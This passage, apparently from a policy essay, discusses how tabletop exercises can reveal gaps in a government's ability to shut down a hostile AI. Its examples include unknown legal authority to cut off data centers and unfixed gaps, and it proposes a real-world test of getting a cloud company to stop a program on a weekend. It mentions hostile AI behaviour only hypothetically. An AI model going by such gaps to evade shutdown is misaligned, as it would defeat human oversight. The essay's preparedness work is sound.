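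This is a good reply when participants hold the real jobs. If an analyst playing the commerce secretary can't think of a law that permits a shutdown, the law may not exist, or the analyst may not know of it. Even real officials can miss gaps. Participants in the health exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa rated the exercises lowest on identifying key gaps. In a discussion, participants can easily say "we would cut off the data center" and move on to the next problem.

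Gaps found in exercises can go unfixed. British authorities found one but left the banking law unchanged for three years. Skryabina and colleagues note that health exercises and real disasters keep producing the same lessons. Each gap therefore needs a named official to fix it and a date for retesting it.

Manchester's experience suggests trying some of this for real. An official could telephone a cloud company on a Saturday night and ask it to find and stop a harmless program that the government had placed there with the company's consent. If nobody with the authority to do so answers, the government has found a gap without having to assume anything about how a hostile AI would behave.
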